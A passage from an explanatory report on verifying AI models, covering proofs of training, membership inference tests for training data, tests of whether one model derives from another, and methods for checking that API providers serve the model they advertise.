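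The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with forms of fine-tuning that change only a small add-on to the model. Even then, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a proof for one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights takes about 250 seconds. A run of 1,000 steps would need almost three days of proving. They cite an estimate that, for full training of a frontier model, existing proofs would add about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself.

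Existing systems also replace the chips' floating-point arithmetic with a simpler kind, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This may not matter much for a single answer, but it is a problem when the aim is to show exactly how a particular set of weights was produced.

Another approach is to prove something about the finished model instead of proving each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the model is to the best possible one for its data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a related method in which the developer proves that the model reaches a promised score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The work required doesn't grow with the length of training. However, this method is poor at finding undeclared data, since a model trained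 on extra books could also reach the promised score.

For large models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a less compute-intensive design that combines zero-knowledge proofs with physical monitoring. The developer commits to the data, starting weights and training procedure in advance, and hashes intermediate results throughout the run. An auditor installs taps on the network cables between the machines so that the developer can't fake a run. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer proves that sampled results from those steps are correct.

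The design uses the same arithmetic as the replay example. If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries misses all of them with probability $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. But the auditor still challenges only some of the steps, so one forged step could go undetected here too. Hardware faults might also cause 100 to 1,000 accidental errors in a very large run. These look just like tampering, so a cheat could try to pass off a forgery as one of them.

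Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't built their protocol, but they estimate that it would raise the developer's costs by 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion weights, and that a deployable prototype would take about three years. The riskiest of their 13 open problems is producing a proof of the gradient calculation in the chips' own arithmetic for a model with even a million weights. Nobody has done this, and if it is impossible, they would have to redesign the whole protocol.

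They prefer this route to certification by special chips, which would sign a record of the training they perform. They estimate that developing and installing such chips would take six to ten years. Verifiers would also have to trust a handful of manufacturers, a serious drawback if the verifier is a rival government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, also favours network taps in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, but it would repeat randomly chosen calculations on isolated computers and keep zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

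| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights; 124 million for the simulated attacks | 1.3% of training cost, plus replays | Statistical tests that new attacks may beat |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The obfuscated attestor |
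| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | 13 billion, with only a small add-on changing | About 250 seconds per step | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Proofs with network taps (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | None | An estimated 2% to 10% of training cost | The taps, the cryptography and the proof software |
| Special verification chips | None | Six to ten years of development | The chip makers |

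### Has anyone used this on a frontier model?

No developer has published any of these proofs for a frontier model. Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first to record language-model training at the billion-weight scale with practical overheads. They ran their test of a 2-billion-weight model on two chips, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,384 chips.

Recent changes in frontier training also make proofs harder. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Much of the training data therefore doesn't exist when the run begins, so Choi and colleagues' method can't compute a seed from it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, models that send each token through only some of their weights, or training across several data centres.

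It is mostly too late to prove what data models already in use were trained on, because a developer has to fix the seed or start the recorder before training begins and can't create a trustworthy record afterwards. Open models such as OLMo 3 are the best candidates for a retrospective check because their data, code and intermediate versions are public. Anyone with enough hardware could replay parts of OLMo 3's training run, but without a committed seed they couldn't rule out a carefully invented history.

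## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on without the developer's help?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a developer trained a model on a large collection of texts, or that one model derives from another. They can rarely show that a particular book or article was in the training data, unless its owner planted a marker in it beforehand or the model reproduces long passages of it.

### The basic test

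Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually call these tests attacks, because they can also expose private information. Most of them start from the loss, or how badly the model predicts the text. The tester wants to know how much lower it is than it would have been without training on that text:

$$\Delta(x) = L_{\text{without}}(x) - L(x)$$

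Here $L(x)$ is the model's average loss per token on text $x$, and $L_{\text{without}}(x)$ is the loss of the same model trained on the same data minus $x$. A tester can measure $L(x)$ if the weights are public or the provider reveals token probabilities, but normally can't measure $L_{\text{without}}(x)$ because no one has trained that second model.

A model's loss on a text is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the model trained on that text. Almost any model has a low loss on a standard rental contract because it resembles thousands of other contracts, while a model may have a high loss on an experimental poem even after training on it.

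The difference is also tiny. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured it in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by repeating the 50-billion-token final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2. They added one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They then compared the resulting model with the one from Ai2's original run, which used the same data in the same order without the added documents.

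Training once on a new document lowered its loss by 0.0221 on average, which makes each token about 2% more likely. Loss fell more for the added document than for its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gap between partners varied widely (standard deviation 0.0309), so a single document's score is weak evidence of whether the model was trained on it.

### Why early results looked better

Researchers who couldn't train a comparison model often compared different texts instead. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 1 January 2023 as unseen. Several tests separated the two groups fairly well.

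*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team tried a program that only counted words and never consulted the language model. When set to misclassify 5% of the newer articles, the program correctly identified 94.7% of the older ones, far more than the best published test. An article's words can reveal its age regardless of what the model has learned, since an article about an event in February 2023, for example, can't date from 2016. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) had already traced apparent successes to such date differences. In most settings, the tests in that paper, run on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, barely beat guessing.

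Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a checkpoint saved partway through training. Because the developers shuffled the data, the texts just before and just after that point are of the same kind, but the checkpoint has seen only the earlier ones. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, none of six published tests did significantly better than chance at telling the two sets apart.

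With a larger sample, Banaei and colleagues found a slight advantage over chance that smaller studies could have missed, but it was too small to be useful in practice. When they allowed each test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, no test without a comparison model identified more than 1.6% of the training documents.

### The strongest tests so far

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained comparison models, which earlier researchers had not used. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random subsets of C4, a collection of web pages. Each text was in about half of the subsets, so they could measure any text's loss on models that had trained on it and on models that hadn't.

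Their test, called LiRA, fits a bell curve to each group of losses and checks which curve better explains the loss of the model under investigation:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x))}$$

If the model's loss is 3.10 and that loss is four times as likely under the first curve as under the second, the ratio is 4.

Most of the results are given as AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When each model was trained for one pass over 20 tokens of data per weight, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and the largest model scored 0.553. In a model with 140 million weights, 287 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a test for whether a text was used in training, rated most likely to be training data weren't in the training data.

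LiRA did much better when a model had trained on the same texts many times. Its AUC was close to 1 after 13 passes over about 524,000 texts. But developers of large models commonly make only one pass through their data.

An accuser needs a low rate of false alarms, so the results of Banaei and colleagues at a 1% false-alarm rate are more informative. Their pre-planned test caught 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. A refined version that accounts for the noise in each document's score caught 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised that to 31.4%, though it caught only 12.5% of scientific papers.

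All these figures rely on a nearly perfect comparison model. A model that Ai2 trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well on the basic test, catching 3.7%. An outsider could therefore do without the exact order, but would still need the rest of the training data, which developers of closed models don't release.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for searching a large archive. Suppose a publisher tests 100,000 articles, of which 200 were in the training data. A test that catches 3.8% of those 200 would correctly flag about eight articles, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would also wrongly flag about 998 others. More than 99% of the flagged articles would be false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise finds that LiRA's precision drops substantially when training texts are rare and developers have guarded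 against overfitting.

Outsiders can detect a text more easily if it appears many times in the training data. Banaei and colleagues caught 79% of the scientific papers that they had added eight times, though this figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs. A famous novel with copies all over the web should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure one. Later fine-tuning didn't remove the evidence, since 89% of the average effect remained after Ai2's full recipe for turning the model into a chatbot.

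Fine-tuning data can be more exposed than pretraining data. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2 at a 1% false-alarm rate, with the original GPT-2 available for comparison. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), which used a different test and dataset, reported 12.42% for a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

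### Why a positive result isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference tests can't give a judge reliable evidence about a commercial model. The judge would need to know how often a test comes back positive when the developer did not use the text. Measuring this directly requires training the model many times without the text, and outsiders lack the data, the training procedure and the money to do that.

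Researchers have tried several substitutes. Comparing the text with newer ones brings back the problem of dates. Using only texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces this problem, but then the test doesn't cover older texts. The developer may also have collected data from the texts' source long before the cutoff, in which case texts published just before it may not be in the training data.

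Another idea is to compare how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts. The final version usually differs in quality, so it might be easier to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it. Publication also affects other text on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still predict "Harry Potter" more easily than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

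This objection is strongest for closed models, since Banaei and colleagues built a good comparison for an open one. It is an objection to treating the result as proof. A publisher could still reasonably use a weak test to decide which developers to investigate, as long as any accusation rests on stronger evidence.

### Planting a random text

According to Zhang and colleagues, one sound method is to plant a random string before the developer collects the data. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it in the code of an article's web page, and keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and finds that the published one has the lowest.

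If the developer never used the published string, the draw had no influence on the model. The model still has a favourite among the 1,000 strings, perhaps because one happens to resemble a common product code. But the newspaper was equally likely to draw any of them, so the chance that it drew the favourite is 1 in 1,000. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the training data or have a comparison model. More generally, if it accepts any rank from 1 to $k$ as a positive result, the false-alarm rate is at most

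$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of strings on the list. Accepting the top ten would give 1%. Requiring two separately drawn strings to come first on their own lists of 1,000 would give one in a million.

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm applies to one test of one model. If the newspaper tested 50 models that had never seen the string, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%. A judge should also ask whether the newspaper made the list in advance, since it could invent 999 unlikely strings afterwards. The newspaper could settle this by publishing a commitment to the list before the draw and holding the draw in public.

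Planting a unique string in a text can't help an author whose book is already online. Failing to detect the string is also only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text, because the developer may have filtered the string out or it may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorize. Repeating the string on many pages makes it easier to detect but also easier to filter out.

Watermarking is a less conspicuous alternative. The owner uses a secret key to slightly favour certain words throughout a text, then looks for the same pattern in the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the watermark when 5% of the training text carried it. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, 5% is about four million novels, so the method looks more useful for smaller fine-tuning datasets.

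### Testing a whole collection

A tester can also combine many documents, because their random variations partly cancel out. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average difference between partners was 0.71 times its standard deviation. For a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and succeeds 80% of the time, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

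The two numbers on top are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The tester would therefore need 13 pairs with the nearly perfect comparison model, 14 with the model trained in a different order, and 87 with only the public checkpoint from before the final stage.

A newspaper with a large archive has far more than 87 articles, but it also needs similar articles that it knows the developer didn't use. If it chooses them badly, it can reach a confident but wrong conclusion. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model hadn't trained on with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had trained on other papers and become better at predicting papers in general, and adding more documents doesn't remove this kind of error.

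A newspaper could prepare for such a test by withholding a random selection of articles from publication, which would make the published and withheld articles comparable. Other sites may still quote the published ones, so the Harry Potter problem remains. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject most existing tests of whole collections as proof, but accept them when the owner chose the published text at random and that text did not influence anything else in the training data.

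### Getting the model to recite a text

The remaining exception needs no comparison model. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a passage has 50 tokens and each could plausibly have been either of two tokens, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible passages. Even after a million prompts, the chance of producing the right one by coincidence is about one in a billion.

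This assumes that all continuations are equally likely, so it works badly for song choruses, legal boilerplate or passages that the prompt already gives away. Recitation also doesn't identify the source, since the developer may have copied the passage from a site that quoted it. A summary is even weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

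Failing to extract a text from a model doesn't show that the developer didn't train on it. Hayes and colleagues looked at the training texts that LiRA, a test for whether a text was in the training data, had correctly identified with the most confidence. They estimated that even the easiest of these to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

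A developer may also want to know whether a competitor secretly built on its model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that requires both models' weights but no training data.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of interchangeable units. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers, so their numbering comes from the random starting weights. Unit 17 of a model usually resembles unit 17 of its fine-tuned copy, but has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 of an independently trained model. A test for whether one model was fine-tuned from another matches each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether their numbers agree. With just ten units, a random matching has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of putting them all in the right order.

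Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama 2 and found all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model had copied Llama 2 and then trained the copy on another 750 billion tokens. A dishonest developer could defeat the test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version based on how the units behave. This version still worked when the units were shuffled and across different designs, but it doesn't give an exact false-alarm rate.

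*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only token probabilities from the suspect model, but the tester must also have the original training data in order. Models retain later texts slightly better because each training step partly overwrites what came before, so the test checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to later texts. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should not show this pattern. The correlation between training order and probability is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the tester has to check many texts.

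| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching units | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs found |
| Training order, with queries | Ordered training data; the suspect's token probabilities, or estimates from its answers | $p$ of at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |
| Training order, from text alone | Ordered training data and a very large sample of the suspect's text | Median $p$ of 0.025 from 1.28 million tokens, for an unmodified model |
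| Training order, from text, with retraining | The same data, but much less text, and enough computing power to repeat the end of training | Median $p$ of 0.0014 from 640 tokens, for a model with 7 billion weights |

The order test can also expose a false statement about training data. According to its documentation, Pythia 2.8B deduped, a popular open model, was trained on data without duplicates. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that what the model had memorized matched the order of the version of the data with duplicates ($p = 10^{-60}$).

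The test mainly helps developers, because they have the ordered training data and authors don't. To let outsiders check a result, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. But finding traces of the declared data doesn't rule out undeclared additions. Liu and Sharma's recorder addresses that problem.

### What the tests could add to the distillation dispute

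On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

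Outsiders can't check these claims about the size of the effect from the statements alone. Anthropic has published a count of the requests that it accuses Moonshot of forwarding to Claude, but the count can't show whether Moonshot trained on the answers, which Moonshot has denied doing.

Zhu and colleagues' test can't show whether one model was distilled from another, because it counts a distilled model as independent. The student learns from the teacher's answers but starts from its own random weights. The training-order test might work in principle, since an American developer could compare its private training order with a Chinese model's public weights. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on fine-tuned and merged models, not distilled ones, and the trace of the training order may be too faint to detect in a model trained only on the teacher's answers.

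Similar answers are weak evidence that one model was derived from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Fingerprinting methods are designed to recognise a model, which doesn't show whose answers it learned from. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) could pick the right model out of 115 known ones 81% of the time.

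Planted text looks more promising. An American company could pick one of 1,000 invented phrases at random and include it in answers to accounts it suspects of distillation. If a Chinese company later released a model's weights, anyone with the list could check whether the model assigns that phrase the highest probability of the 1,000. A watermark would be harder to notice, and watermarked text could easily make up 5% of a fine-tuning dataset consisting largely of another model's answers.

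A positive result would show that the developer trained on the marked answers, but not how it got them, since a customer might have posted them online. The company marking its answers would also have to secretly alter what it tells some customers, including any it wrongly suspects. Invented phrases could mislead those customers, so a watermark that only affects the choice between equally good words would be easier to defend.

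## Can a user tell from the answers alone which model is running?

Users who compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the right model can often detect a substitute that is very different and answers every request. They are much less likely to notice light quantization or a swap that affects only a few requests. Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider on their own, so comparing answers is still worth doing.

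What a user can learn depends on what they can compare the answers with. They can check a service against the published weights of an open model, check a closed model against its own past answers, or compare an unknown model with a library of known ones.

### Asking the model its name

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models 500 times each to identify themselves and their developer. The models gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Their answers about their size or numerical precision were correct less than 5% of the time. A customer who paid for the largest Llama model but got the smallest would therefore still be told that it was Llama.

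A system prompt can also change how a model answers when asked which model it is. Cai and colleagues told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally identified themselves as LLaMA, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt. A model can't inspect the server it runs on, so its answer comes from its training and its input.

### Comparing a service with published weights

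*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for open models that needs only the text of the answers. The user sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a copy of the reference weights. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a random snippet of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. They used an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from the service and 250 from the reference copy.

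The next step is to measure how similar any two answers to the same prompt are. The simplest measure worked best. It counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $L$ is the maximum length. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity within each group of answers to the similarity between the groups:

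$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

The first term is the average similarity between two reference answers, the second is the average similarity between two service answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between a reference answer and a service answer. If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is "The shop sells". The reference weights produce "red wool socks" and "red wool hats", and the service returns "blue silk hats" and "blue silk socks". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. Of the four pairs that combine a reference answer with a service answer, two match in one position and two don't match at all, so they match in 0.5 positions on average. The discrepancy is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

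To find out whether 3 is unusually large, the user shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, and the other two ways give 0 and −3 (small samples can produce negative values). The actual grouping has the highest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so the result is weak evidence. With ten answers from each side, there are 92,378 ways to form two equal groups, so a real difference can be distinguished from chance.

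With a 5% false-alarm rate and ten answers per prompt, the test detected alterations to a model (several levels of quantization and a watermark) with a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect, even when the test compared characters instead of tokens. It caught every swap except some between Llama models, where it caught about 75%.

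Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) in summer 2024. An endpoint passed if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's Llama weights. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes that could affect answers. It had disclosed quantization, so a pass doesn't establish that a provider runs the weights at full precision. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. The survey is more than two years old and is weak evidence about today's providers, but it showed that outsiders could run such an audit for less than a dollar per endpoint.

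### One-word answers

Language models are bad at picking random numbers, and different models favour different numbers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

Bruckner turned this quirk into a test with ten short tasks, including naming a random city, a favourite colour and the result of a coin flip. The test used each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 probes. The study covered 165 models from 53 providers, usually with 30 answers per probe, and cost $34.44 in total.

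The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far apart two models' answers to a probe are:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ give the share of each answer for the two models, and $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how varied the answers are. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. Suppose one model always says 42, and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half. Their entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The averaged shares are 75% for 42 and 25% for 37, with an entropy of 0.81, so the distance is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

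To verify a model, the user averages the distance over the probes and accepts the provider's claim if the average is below a threshold. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts wrong ones.

| Probes | Queries, at 15 per probe | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
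| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These figures are probably optimistic. The same-model comparisons used two halves of the same data, collected over the same period. Most of the different-model comparisons were between unrelated models, whereas a dishonest seller might well substitute a cheaper model from the same family.

The test is also less accurate when the trusted copy and the suspect service run on different systems, as they normally do in an audit. The chance that a genuine match scores better than a wrong one fell from 97% to 88%. Of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, ten gave answers that were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of these providers may have altered the model, or the test may have raised false alarms, and an auditor can't tell which from the answers alone.

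*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The method is meant for checking relays, which resell access to other companies' models. The user asks the model five questions, 50 times each. Each question requires a choice from a small set of options, such as letters or colours. The user then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question, which in most cases came from the developer's own service.

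A chi-squared test, which compares how often each option came up, gives a p-value for each question. The method then combines the five p-values, giving the most weight to the strongest evidence, so it can detect a swap that shows up in the answers to only one question. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. Even the hardest swap to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, had an average p-value of about 0.005. The test looks good at detecting complete swaps, but for some models, even a minor change in configuration made the right model fail.

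### Naming an unknown model

Bruckner's fingerprints could often identify a model's family. The nearest fingerprint belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers typically are to each other. That is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's origins. But heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's ancestry, and one of Nvidia's models based on Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen than to any Llama model.

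Temperature is a bigger problem. Hu and colleagues found that lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more than switching to another model in the same family typically did. Lowering it to 0.7 had about as much effect as switching to a different family. Bruckner's main fingerprints all use a temperature of 1.0, so a provider that quietly overrides the setting could make the model it promised look like a different one.

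DISTDNA, Hu and colleagues' method, reduces this problem by storing eight fingerprints of each known model, taken at different settings. It collects four answers to each of 20 prompts, converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the closest stored fingerprint using the maximum mean discrepancy. A trained classifier raised its accuracy from the 81% mentioned in the previous section to 90%. On 86 chat services, it was right 87% of the time overall and 83% of the time for those asked to reason before answering, whereas Bruckner had to exclude models whose reasoning can't be turned off.

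DISTDNA is much less reliable when the true model isn't in its library. With a threshold set to accept about 95% of known models, it also accepted 83.5% of unknown models, misidentifying each as one in its library. Adding a trained filter reduced the share of unknown models accepted to 52%.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers with the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. This is stronger evidence that customers weren't getting GPT-5 than that they were getting GLM-4-9B in particular.

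### Watching a closed model for changes

When a closed model is available only from its developer, users have no independent copy to compare it with. They can still test it repeatedly and look for changes.

The cheapest method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the test averages them over many requests and compares two periods:

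$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI. To limit false alarms, they counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation.

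Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many providers' models, returned log probabilities. Their method works without them by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input, tiny numerical variations change which token it gives, so both appear across repeated queries. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears.

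The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If the tie is exact, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same answer all three times to one prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance ($0.25^5$) of doing so for all five. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. They had earlier checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. According to Together AI's public changelog, one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a newer one.

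Border inputs work best at temperature zero, which some closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't allow. Both methods need a measurement from before the change, so they can't show that the model was the right one to begin with. They also can't distinguish a change in weights from a change in server software.

### Where the tests fail

A provider that replaces only some of the answers is harder to catch. Suppose half of a cheaper model's answers are ones the advertised model never gives. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the user needs 19 requests if the provider sends 30% of requests to the cheaper model, and about 750 if it sends 0.8%. In practice, the two models' answers overlap more than this, so tests need more requests.

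*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports detecting 30% substitution 85% of the time with a 1.7% false-alarm rate, but only for pairs of models that were different enough. When Cai and colleagues tried a subtler case, in which 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of the same model, model equality testing did no better than chance.

Light quantization is hard to detect even when it affects every answer. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original models' text from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed close to 50%. Benchmarks didn't help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Customers may not lose much if the answers are that similar, but they are still paying for a model they didn't get, and small average differences can hide larger ones on particular tasks.

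All of these methods depend on the provider treating test questions like any others. A provider that recognises them could use the right model for the test and a cheaper one for everyone else. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, since requests for random colours and cities look ordinary, but the study didn't test whether fingerprints survive rewording. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. A provider caught doing either would find it hard to claim an innocent mistake, which may be some deterrent.

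### What a user could run today

| Question | Test | What the user needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this service match the open weights? | Model equality testing | A trusted copy of the weights; 250 answers | Less than $1 in 2024, plus running the copy |
| Is a reseller passing on the real model? | Five multiple-choice questions | Access to the official service; 250 answers | $0.003 to $0.05, plus $0.06 to $0.96 once for the reference |
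| Has this endpoint changed? | Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year |
| Has this endpoint changed? | Border inputs | Temperature zero | $0.52 a year |
| Which model is this? | One-word answers | A library of fingerprints | About $0.21 per model in the library |

The reseller test is probably the most useful for a business today, because it is cheap, works on current closed models, and directly checks whether customers are getting the model they pay for. The code for several of these methods is public, but using it takes some programming skill and API access. Someone using a chat app would have to type the same question dozens of times, and the app's hidden instructions could change the answers. It would be more practical for one organisation to monitor popular services and publish the results for everyone.

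### Why a difference isn't proof of misconduct

These tests show that two sets of answers differ, but an honest provider's answers can differ too. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts at temperature zero through the same open models on several services and on their own machines, and the outputs never matched exactly. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14 of them. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. Whether that quantization counts as misconduct depends on what the provider promised. A retrieval tool or an added system prompt could also make the right model fail the test.

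In 2024, Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than those generated with Meta's weights. Either a different model or the same model with different sampling settings could explain this.

A user who finds a difference should therefore repeat the test on another day, try several providers, and check the changelog before accusing anyone. Asking the provider may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

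## Can secure hardware and signed records show what is running?

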